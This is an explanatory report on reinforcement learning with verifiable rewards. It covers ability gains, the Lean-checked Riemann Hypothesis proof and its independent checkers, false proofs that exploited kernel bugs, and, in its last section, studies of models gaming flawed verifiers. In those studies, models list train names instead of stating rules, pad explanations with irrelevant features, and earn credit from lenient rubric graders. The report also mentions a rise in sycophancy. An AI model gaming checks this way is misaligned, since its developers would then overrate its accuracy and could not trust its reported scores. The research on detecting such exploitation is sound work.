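Search also has a smaller role in RLVR than in AlphaZero, whose network learned to copy a tree search that chose better moves than the network did alone. In RLVR, the model learns from its own unaided attempts after a program has identified the successful ones. A long chain of reasoning partly replaces search, since the model can try an approach, find a mistake and go back.

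Developers can add more search after training. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competitive programming problems. They also rewarded it for correctly predicting whether a program would pass its tests, so that it learned to judge programs as well as write them. They then ran 16 copies of the model in parallel, each going through up to 16 rounds of writing, judging and revising a program. The system submitted one program per problem, which was correct about as often as at least one of 16 ordinary attempts was. It generated an average of 7.6 million tokens (word fragments) per problem.

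### Questions that keep up with the model

A fixed set of questions gets easier as a language model improves, whereas AlphaZero's games stayed close because its opponent improved as fast as it did. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 passes, with eight attempts at each problem. Problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16 percent of the training to 64 percent by the end. Its accuracy on new problems stopped improving after about the fifth pass.

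One remedy is to supply new questions of suitable difficulty. *RLVE* (2025) tested this on a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 hours of computation on H100 chips. Training it for another 3,600 hours on the same 136,000 problems raised its average score on six benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points, while about 1,100 hours of training on tasks that adapted to the model raised it by 3.37 points.

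In *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model writes its own questions. It proposes short programs and inputs, and a computer runs them to find the outputs, so nobody has to know the answers. The computer also rejects programs that fail, are unsafe or give inconsistent results. The model then practices predicting an output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits a set of examples. This resembles self-play, but there is no opponent looking for weaknesses, and the model can practice only on tasks that a computer can run.

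### Whether RLVR teaches new abilities

AlphaZero had to discover every strategy it used. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR leads to similar discoveries or only makes a model more likely to give right answers that it could already produce occasionally. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

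pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@256, as in this invented example:

| | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@256 before | Pass@256 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 30% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Problem B | 2% | 0.05% | 99% | 12% |
| Average | 16% | 40% | 99.7% | 56% |

The model is now much better on average, but it has almost lost the ability to solve problem B.

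In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. With one attempt, models did better after RLVR, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its RLVR-trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR does not produce new ways of reasoning, though imitating a stronger model can.

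One objection is that a base model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right number. To check this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one benchmark, the base model gave at least one valid argument for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model did so for 23. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) found instead that RLVR improved on the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024, when an attempt counted only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. But guessing can't easily explain the coding results, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

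The group calculation suggests why RLVR might be limited in this way. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 will include a success only 1.6 percent of the time. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that every advantage is zero in all other groups, so the model learns nothing from those attempts at problems just beyond its reach.

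But a model can still learn from easier problems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) emphasizes that the chance of completing a long argument falls exponentially with its length. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60 percent of the time, it will succeed about once in 27,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on shorter problems raises the rate to 90 percent per step, the model will solve the long problem in 12 percent of attempts. It is partly a matter of definition whether this is a new ability or an old one made more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem it practically never solved before.

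Experiments from 2026 show both gains and losses. Chen and colleagues followed problems that their base model had failed 256 times in a row. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost a larger number of problems that it had been able to solve. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. When the researchers trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. (A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60 percent of the time, so some of the apparently new solutions may have been possible all along.)

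*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) supports this account of the losses. It tested a method meant to keep the model from losing the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally, and found that most of the method's advantage came from preventing those losses.

Cai and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. They then added a few worked solutions from a teacher model for 20 problems per round, chosen near the edge of each model's ability, which brought pass@256 to 9.8 points above the base models. Because the solutions came from another model, this result is compatible with the view that RLVR by itself mostly draws on abilities the base model already has.

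*AuXSpec* (November 2026) gives the strongest evidence that RLVR can produce new abilities. A model with 27 billion parameters learned to write formal specifications of what programs should do. On 300 problems with up to 256 attempts at each, it solved 96.3 percent after RLVR, compared with 85.7 percent before. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed only one that the starting model solved. It also did better with 8 attempts than the starting model did with 256. The gap was still narrowing at 256 attempts, and the result comes from a single model on a specialized task, but it is the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found.

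The same results can be interpreted as evidence for or against the claim that RLVR gives models new abilities. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, report that RLVR raised a model's accuracy from 58.0 to 61.3 percent with one attempt and from 94.5 to 96.9 percent with 256. They conclude that the model already had the knowledge, which is reasonable for most of the problems. But the share it failed to solve in 256 attempts also fell, from 5.5 to 3.1 percent. *KARL* (2026) argues for new abilities because its trained search agent did better with two attempts than the base model did with sixteen. Sixteen attempts are too few to establish this, since the base models studied by Yue and colleagues often needed many more to match the trained models.

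Other researchers have tested whether models can learn to combine skills. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with a model that could already apply individual functions to strings of text. After reinforcement learning on combinations of functions, it could handle combinations it had never seen, including longer ones. Training the model to predict text from the same data did not have this effect. *Select and Improve* (2026) found no such improvement on a different kind of problem unless the model had seen some examples of combined skills beforehand. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved separate mathematical skills, but accuracy stayed near zero in most settings when a problem required a new strategy.

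The case that reinforcement learning gives models new abilities is weakest for factual recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made models better at recalling facts, but that their lead over the original models shrank as the number of attempts approached 256. This is unsurprising, because a model can sometimes build a new argument from steps it knows, but it usually can't work out an obscure fact from other facts.

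Ordinary RLVR seems mostly to make a model's existing abilities more reliable, though the model often loses some rare ones. Training on well-chosen problems can extend what a model is able to solve. Neither effect limits a model to human level. A model that learns to give reliably the kind of answer it used to find once in a thousand attempts may outperform any person, even if every one of those answers was possible before training.

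### Performance on checkable tasks in 2026

Models have since far surpassed DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, a September 2026 article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from the research organization Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 percent when Tier 4 was new, in July 2025. The two scores are not exactly comparable because Epoch later corrected the set and cut it from 50 problems to 43. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

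This score doesn't show how much of Astra's ability came from RLVR. It also doesn't mean that models can solve most open problems, since they score low on HorizonMath. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is stronger evidence of ability beyond human level, because there was no known proof to compare it with.

### Transfer to tasks without a verifier

If practice on checkable tasks also made models better at everything else, the lack of a verifier would matter less. DeepSeek's records allow a rough test, because Guo and colleagues measured the company's general-purpose model, DeepSeek-R1, after each stage of training. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard use a language model to judge responses to general requests:

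| Stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating example answers | 59.0 | 50.1 | 77.0 |
| RLVR | 74.0 | 55.8 | 73.2 |
| Imitating more examples | 78.1 | 62.1 | 75.6 |
| RLVR combined with reward models | 79.8 | 87.6 | 92.3 |

The first RLVR stage raised the AIME score by 15 points, but it raised AlpacaEval by less than 6 and lowered ArenaHard by almost 4. The large gains on general requests came in the last stage, which included a reward model that DeepSeek trained on another language model's preferences. DeepSeek used preference rewards for only the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that training on them for longer could lead the model to exploit them.

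This evidence is limited because it comes from one model that is old by 2026 standards. Language models that judge responses may also favor a familiar style over better reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero scored only 24.7 on AlpacaEval, but its responses were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, which probably lowered its score regardless of how well it reasoned.

Yuan and colleagues found clearer transfer. After their model learned to combine skills on one task, it could also combine skills on another task for which it had learned only the individual skills. But a program could check the answers to both tasks, so the result is little evidence about writing, advice or moral judgment. Models can also behave worse elsewhere as they improve on checkable tasks. For example, Yang and colleagues measured a rise in sycophancy.

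## Machine-checked proofs too long for people to read

Training a language model on final answers can reinforce a wrong argument that reaches the right answer. A proof checker avoids this by examining every step. Mathematicians used Lean, a proof-checking language, to certify Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before anyone, including Alpöge, fully understood it. How far to trust such a certificate depends on what Lean checks and what it leaves to people.

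### How Lean checks a proof

In most programming languages, a type is a kind of value, such as "whole number", and a term is an expression that has some type, such as 3 or 2 + 5. Lean extends this to mathematics by treating every statement as a type and each proof of the statement as a term of that type. It checks a proof by confirming that the term has the right type, much as other languages stop a programmer from multiplying a number by a name.

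Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2025), introduces it with a definition of odd numbers, a theorem, a correct proof and an incorrect one. A number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. A Lean theorem that 7 is odd could look like this:

`theorem seven_odd : ∃ k : Nat, 7 = 2 * k + 1 := ⟨3, rfl⟩`

The statement is between the first colon and `:=`. It means that some whole number k satisfies 7 = 2k + 1. The proof comes after `:=` and has two parts, the number 3 and `rfl`, which tells Lean to calculate both sides and confirm that they agree. Since 2 × 3 + 1 is 7, Lean accepts the proof. With 4 in place of 3, the right side would be 9, and Lean would reject it.

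Longer arguments work the same way. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, so Lean only has to check that the function receives an input of the right type. A proof with millions of steps takes longer to check, but each step is just as routine.

Lean divides this work between two programs, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática* explains. The elaborator, a large program, translates what people or models write, shortcuts included, into a minimal language, and the small kernel then checks the result step by step. If the elaborator makes a mistake, the kernel should reject the faulty result, so the system's soundness depends mainly on the kernel.

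### What the kernel does not check

Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that the statement means what its author intended. If someone mistakenly defined n as odd when n = k + 1 for some whole number k, Lean would accept a proof that 8 is odd, with k = 7. Contradictory assumptions cause a similar problem. A theorem about every number greater than 3 and less than 2 is true whatever it concludes, because no such number exists.

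A proof may also be unfinished. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* shows a theorem that 2 = 2 whose proof is just the word `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing argument. Authors can also add axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Neither is hard to detect, because Lean can list every axiom and placeholder a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms.

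DeepMind's AlphaProof applies the AlphaZero method to Lean. The claims left to prove are the board position, proof steps are the moves, and a complete proof that Lean accepts is a win. According to Lean FRO, AlphaProof contributed to the company's silver-medal result at the Olympiad, which *Nature* published in November 2025. No person has to judge the proofs during training, but a person or a model has to write each starting statement in Lean, whereas chess always starts from the same position. If the statement is mistranslated, the system may give a valid proof of a different theorem from the one intended.

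### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann Hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that all the other zeros are complex numbers with real part 1/2.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The files also prove the Riemann hypothesis for a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions. According to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), he began serious work on 6 October and found the crucial combination of methods on 15 November.

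Levent Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics, according to Hindustan Times. Stepanov's proof relies on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced the technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Claude suggested a chain of length √X for a certain sum over the first X numbers, according to a letter quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

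Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. In a footnote, he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out. He warned that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense", but he expected the Lean code to settle any doubt. He also claimed that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but three days later said he had been joking.

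A mathematician normally vouches for a proof by understanding it, and others then try to understand it too. Here the author couldn't fully understand the proof and nobody else had time to try, so confidence in it rested on Lean and on the people who checked how he had used it.

### Certification in one day

Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published four questions to ask about any proof that someone claims to have checked in Lean:

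1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile, which means that Lean can process all of it without errors?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Does it exploit a flaw in Lean?

On 21 November, the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the statement and its proof, answering all four questions in the proof's favor. Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the communities' joint statement, which IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reproduces in full.

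The first question was easier to answer because Alpöge had not written the statement himself. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that had already put the zeta function and a formal statement of the hypothesis into Mathlib, so nobody could have adapted the wording to suit this proof. The statement fits on one line, but it depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. Mathlib also contains proofs that the function as defined has known properties of the zeta function, such as equaling −1/2 at 0 and having zeros at the negative even numbers. A wrong definition would probably have made at least one of these proofs impossible. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also checked whether the proof could be used to derive other statements equivalent to the hypothesis.

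Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file of raw proof data. Sutherland rebuilt the file on a machine without a network connection, and ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that all 61.5 billion bytes matched.

The third question matters because a library this large could redefine a familiar name somewhere, so that a line that looks like the Riemann Hypothesis means something else. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (pengowray, 2026) shows that two short files contain the whole claim and the other 175,185 support it. The communities wrote a new file that used only Mathlib and contained only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, so they did not have to rely on reading those two files. Two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement.

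The checks for the fourth question ran on an export, a plain record of the definitions, theorems and proof terms that a checker can read without running any of the author's code. Lean source files, by contrast, can run programs while they compile, so malicious code in them could in principle interfere with the software around the kernel.

### What independent checkers add

Several programs then checked the proof:

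| Checker | Distinguishing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | The official checker | Accepted all 175,187 files |
| nanoda | Written independently in Rust | Accepted the proof in about 28 minutes |
| lean4lean | Written in Lean itself | Accepted all files, five of them after Sutherland raised a limit on calculation steps |
| con-leche | Comes with a proof of its own soundness | Accepted the proof in about 3 minutes |
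| con-ron | Comes with a proof of its own soundness | Accepted the proof |

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the basic reason for checking a proof with more than one version of Lean's kernel. Lean has had bugs, like any software, but a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another written in a different programming language.

Suppose a false proof has a 1 percent chance of getting past any one checker, and the checkers fail independently. Its chance of getting past three is then one in a million. But if there is also a 0.1 percent chance that the checkers share a flaw that lets the proof through, perhaps because their programmers followed the same mistaken rule, the overall risk stays at about one in a thousand, however many more checkers people add.

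The soundness proofs for con-leche and con-ron address this shared risk by showing, relative to ordinary set theory, that these two checkers cannot accept a false proof. They cover both the logic Lean uses and how the checkers apply it, but not the computer that runs the checkers or errors in the formal statement. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* slightly overstates the case in claiming that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs at once. The checkers could all work correctly on a badly written statement, though that is very unlikely here.

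### False proofs that passed

The assumption that checkers fail independently is weakest when a person or system is searching for a proof that passes. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

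The false disproof exploited a bug in the kernel and also passed an outdated version of an independent checker because of a different bug. The calculation that assumes independent failures would make this combination seem very improbable. An independent checker also gives less protection if nobody keeps it up to date.

In September 2026, another false proof, this time of Fermat's Last Theorem, used a fault outside the kernel. Mathematicians have known the theorem to be true since the 1990s. The false proof was unrelated to Anthropic's genuine formalization, which the company had finished around the start of that month, according to Computational Complexity (2026). A sound kernel can't prevent this kind of failure on its own, because people see the kernel's result only through other software. Inert exports and separate comparison programs reduce how much of that software people have to trust.

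A surprising conclusion can sometimes alert mathematicians to a false proof. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture, for example, would surprise most mathematicians and lead them to examine it closely. A proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would not raise the same suspicion, nor would a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, which mathematicians had long assumed to be true. Catching an error in Alpöge's proof therefore depended more on the checks.

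Language models make such faults easier to find, whatever the purpose of the search. For example, a search for kernel bugs in March 2026 used Claude Opus 4.6. Developers who train models against Lean have a particular reason to find bugs first, because training could reinforce any false proof the kernel accepted.

There is no sign that the Riemann proof exploits a bug. It passed several current checkers, including the two with soundness proofs, and the communities took specific precautions against faults outside the kernel.

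### A rewrite in 76,000 lines

A shorter version of the proof has since provided more evidence. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two rewrites that prove the same five theorems as the original, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted the compact version in a five-hour run. His computers did not allow the comparison program's usual protective isolation, but Sutherland's runs with that isolation reached the same result.

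The original was much longer than necessary. IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that volunteers found the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of the code. Most of the rest builds tools for that argument, including established theories that Mathlib lacked. But the volunteers could remove only about 8 percent by deleting unused code, and their trimmed version never compiled.

Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long, flat proof, looked for simplifications, and then grouped the result back into definitions. Some parts needed completely new arguments. Claude wrote all the Lean code, and the people mostly gave direction and advice. This resembles a program search in which the checker rules out invalid versions and shorter valid versions count as better. People could safely accept large changes they had not read, because a change that broke the argument would fail the check.

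If the first proof had depended on an obscure bug somewhere in its 17 million lines, the bug seems unlikely to have survived this rewriting. But the two versions aren't independent, because Claude wrote both and the rewrite began from the original.

Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that by the start of December people had raised minor technical and terminological objections, but nobody had substantiated a serious error. Sutherland put the chance that something strange was going on at "approximately zero". James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, was 98 or 99 percent certain that the proof was correct, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can*.

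Human checking has sometimes left experts less than certain that a proof is correct. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees studied it for four years and said they were "99 percent certain". Hales then started a project to check the proof by computer, which finished in 2014. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof in a day because he had released it in a form that a computer could check.

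### Results with only some of their steps checked

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the results total 249 pages, had a stated computing cost of about $2,000, and all had Lean proofs. Most AI-generated mathematics is checked less thoroughly. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, only some of which were formalized. Readers have to rely on mathematicians to find errors in the rest, and a model can write manuscripts much faster than mathematicians can referee them.

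A Lean proof can also leave out something important. On the same day as the Riemann announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster posted a paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Its proof depended on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

On 29 November, the company Axiom Math announced an extension of the Riemann proof to further functions. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles and adds exactly three axioms, which are meant to represent published theorems. If one of them doesn't match the theorem it cites, the result may be wrong even though Lean has accepted every step. Root.cz therefore treats the extension as not yet fully confirmed. Reviewers can still use the certificate to see which three statements to examine.

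### Using a proof that nobody can explain

A certified theorem is useful even to someone who doesn't understand its proof. Mathematicians have proved many results, including some in computing, by assuming the generalized Riemann Hypothesis. Those that need it only for Dirichlet L-functions now hold without that assumption, and people can use them without following Alpöge's argument.

But mathematicians wanted more than confirmation of the Riemann Hypothesis. In a March 2026 interview, Terence Tao said they prize such problems partly because solving one should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. A certificate establishes that the proof works but doesn't identify the new idea or where else it might apply. Maynard was "super excited" about the result, though AI's role in producing it struck him as "slightly unsatisfying". On the day of the announcement,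 Tao expected the proof to take some time to digest. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, considered the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but noted that no human yet understood it.

People have made some progress since then. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (nasqret, 2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate about the primes and two well-understood steps that lead from it to the hypothesis. Rubinstein wrote a guide with help from Claude and two other AI systems, and its second version is 265 pages long. It derives the hypothesis from a main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further assumptions, none of which it fully proves. Two other expositions are 1,687 and 1,155 pages long. AI systems did much of the writing, and no independent reader has fully reviewed either.

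These explanations are harder to check than the proof itself. Lean can confirm that a shorter proof establishes the same theorem, but it can't confirm that an English summary describes the main idea correctly and includes everything important. A model could give a clear and convincing account that misrepresents what the code does, and readers would have to understand the code to notice the error.

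The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, has not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance by mathematicians worldwide, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute still listed the problem as unsolved on its website on 22 November. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules dated from "a pre-AI era". As of December, no journal had published a complete human-readable account of the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026).

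## How optimizing systems exploit flawed verifiers

Most verifiers for training language models are far less reliable than Lean. Tests miss wrong programs, answer checkers reject right answers because of their formatting, and language models that grade other models give credit for things an answer never mentions. These errors matter more when right answers are rare, and training can make the errors more frequent.

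### Rare right answers

Suppose a model writes 10,000 answers to a problem and 1 percent of them are right. A verifier that accepts every right answer and 1 percent of the wrong ones will accept 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones, so about half of the accepted answers are right. On a harder problem, where only 0.1 percent of the answers are right, the same verifier accepts 10 right answers and about 100 wrong ones, so only about 9 percent of the accepted answers are right.

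If p is the share of answers that are right and f is the verifier's false-positive rate, then

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + f(1 − p))

The same verifier becomes less trustworthy as right answers become rarer:

| Answers that are right | Accepted answers that are right, with f = 1% | False-positive rate needed to make that share 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.11% |
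| 0.1% | 9% | 0.011% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0011% |

A system that keeps trying until an answer passes the verifier will eventually get one accepted, but that answer is no more likely to be right than one accepted after fewer attempts.

The table also assumes that the verifier catches the same fraction of wrong answers on every problem and from every model. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier with no access to reference answers. It rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one, because the stronger model's mistakes were harder to spot.

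### What training adds

Selection leaves the model as it was, but training makes accepted answers more common, including the wrong ones. In the ideal solution that Shapira and colleagues describe for RLHF, training multiplies each response's probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The same formula applies to RLVR with a penalty for straying from the original model. If the factor is 1,000 for accepted answers and 1 for rejected ones, the first example changes like this:

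| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1% | 48% |
| Wrong but accepted | 0.99% | 47% |
| Rejected | 98% | 5% |

The model has become much more accurate, but almost half of its answers are now wrong answers that pass the verifier. A developer who sees only the verifier's scores would think the model was right 95 percent of the time.

In this ideal case, the ratio of right to wrong accepted answers stays the same, because both receive the same reward. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) use this case as a baseline for judging whether real training makes a model exploit its verifier more. They show that training on a single question tends to favor whichever accepted answer is already more common, so a common wrong answer can displace a rarer right one.

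*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when training lowers accuracy. Suppose the verifier's acceptance rate rises from 50 to 60 percent, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20 to 40 percent. Right answers then fall from 40 to 36 percent of the total, even though the reward has gone up. This decline can reinforce itself, because as wrong answers make up more of the accepted ones, they have more influence on the next update.

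### Listing trains instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles about trains. The model reads a description of several trains and their cars, is told which trains go east and which go west, and has to find a rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier applies the model's answer to the same trains and checks the directions. An answer that lists the eastbound trains by name passes, although it is useless for any other train.

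To catch answers that list names instead of stating a rule, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars and applied the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names fails.

Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles. GPT-5 took the shortcut four times, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano took it on 184 of the 250 hardest puzzles. GPT-5 mini never took it at its lowest reasoning effort, but took it 32 times at medium effort and more than 80 times at high effort. Over 90 percent of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles.

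Helff and colleagues conclude that the behavior is specific to models trained with RLVR, since models such as GPT-4o never took the shortcut. That comparison is fairly weak, because outsiders can't be sure how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three open Olmo models trained with RLVR never took the shortcut either. The third, which was trained for longer, took it 13 times.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the original verifier and one with the renaming check. With the original verifier, the model's reward and its score under the renaming check rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, the reward was about 3.5 points higher on a 10-point scale. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

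### Leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the errors in a test suite that people use and found much less harm. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, while an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the problems, rewarding it with the original tests in one set of runs and the extended tests in the other. Everything else was the same, and Zhang had committed to the main analysis before collecting the data.

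The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on new problems scored with the extra tests, the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points, and according to the analysis, the true gap was probably below 0.75 points.

Zhang also inspected all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. Only about 48 percent were wrong, because the stricter tests also reject some acceptable programs. Training therefore often rewarded real bugs, but they did not become more common as it went on. The untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs, so training seems to have selected existing mistakes. The models were small and trained for only 400 steps, so larger models in longer runs might still learn to exploit such tests.

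### Padded explanations

Researchers usually have to estimate how much a flawed verifier has misled a model, because they have no perfect verifier to compare it with. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task with a perfect verifier. Rules decide whether an AI agent may take an action, based on ten features such as the user's role and the tool involved. A 4-billion-parameter model has to explain each decision by citing the features responsible for it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features are responsible for each decision.

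The true score is the harmonic mean of two fractions: the share of cited features that matter, and the share of features that matter that the model cited. If the model cites eight features, including the only three that matter, the fractions are 3/8 and 1, and the score is 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375, or about 0.55.

One flawed verifier checked only whether the features cited in an explanation were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that cited every feature always passed. After 150 steps of training with this verifier, the proxy score was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. In these runs, the model cited about eight features per explanation. Training with the exact verifier raised the true score to 0.871, so the model could have learned the task.

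A verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every answer full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. Random errors weakened the signal, while using a language model as a judge did no harm. The verifier that ignored padding lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, clearly in seven, but the size of the loss varied too much to predict.

### Rubrics and learned graders

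Many questions have no single right answer that a program could check. For these, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and have a language model decide which criteria an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This is more specific than asking a model for an overall impression, but the grader can still misjudge any criterion.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. A weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, provided the reward in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, provided it in others. Before training, the weak grader agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of science criteria, while the stronger grader agreed on 92 percent of both.

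Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which the grader had just begun to give credit, and calculated how often the whole panel rejected that credit:

| | Weak grader, start | Weak grader, end | Strong grader, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The panel can also make mistakes, though its members agree with human graders about as well as people agree with each other. The pattern was similar on a separate medical benchmark, where the model's score under the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its score under the strong grader was still improving at the end.

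Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited claims the answer had only implied, and accepted statements that were merely on the right topic.

A better grader did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. Gupta and Joshi found that judges using the rubrics preferred the model trained with the strong grader, but judges without them preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent of prompts. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate and less concise. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, so a model could raise its score by adding claims, and the rubric might not penalize false ones.

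### Two accounts of noisy verifiers

These results fit into a wider disagreement over whether RLVR tolerates errors in its verifier or amplifies them.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) argue in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that training can tolerate some verifier errors. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of answers. A reversed group pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction, so if each group is reversed with probability q, the average push is 1 − 2q times its normal strength. With 20 percent of groups reversed, the push is 60 percent as strong and still in the right direction.

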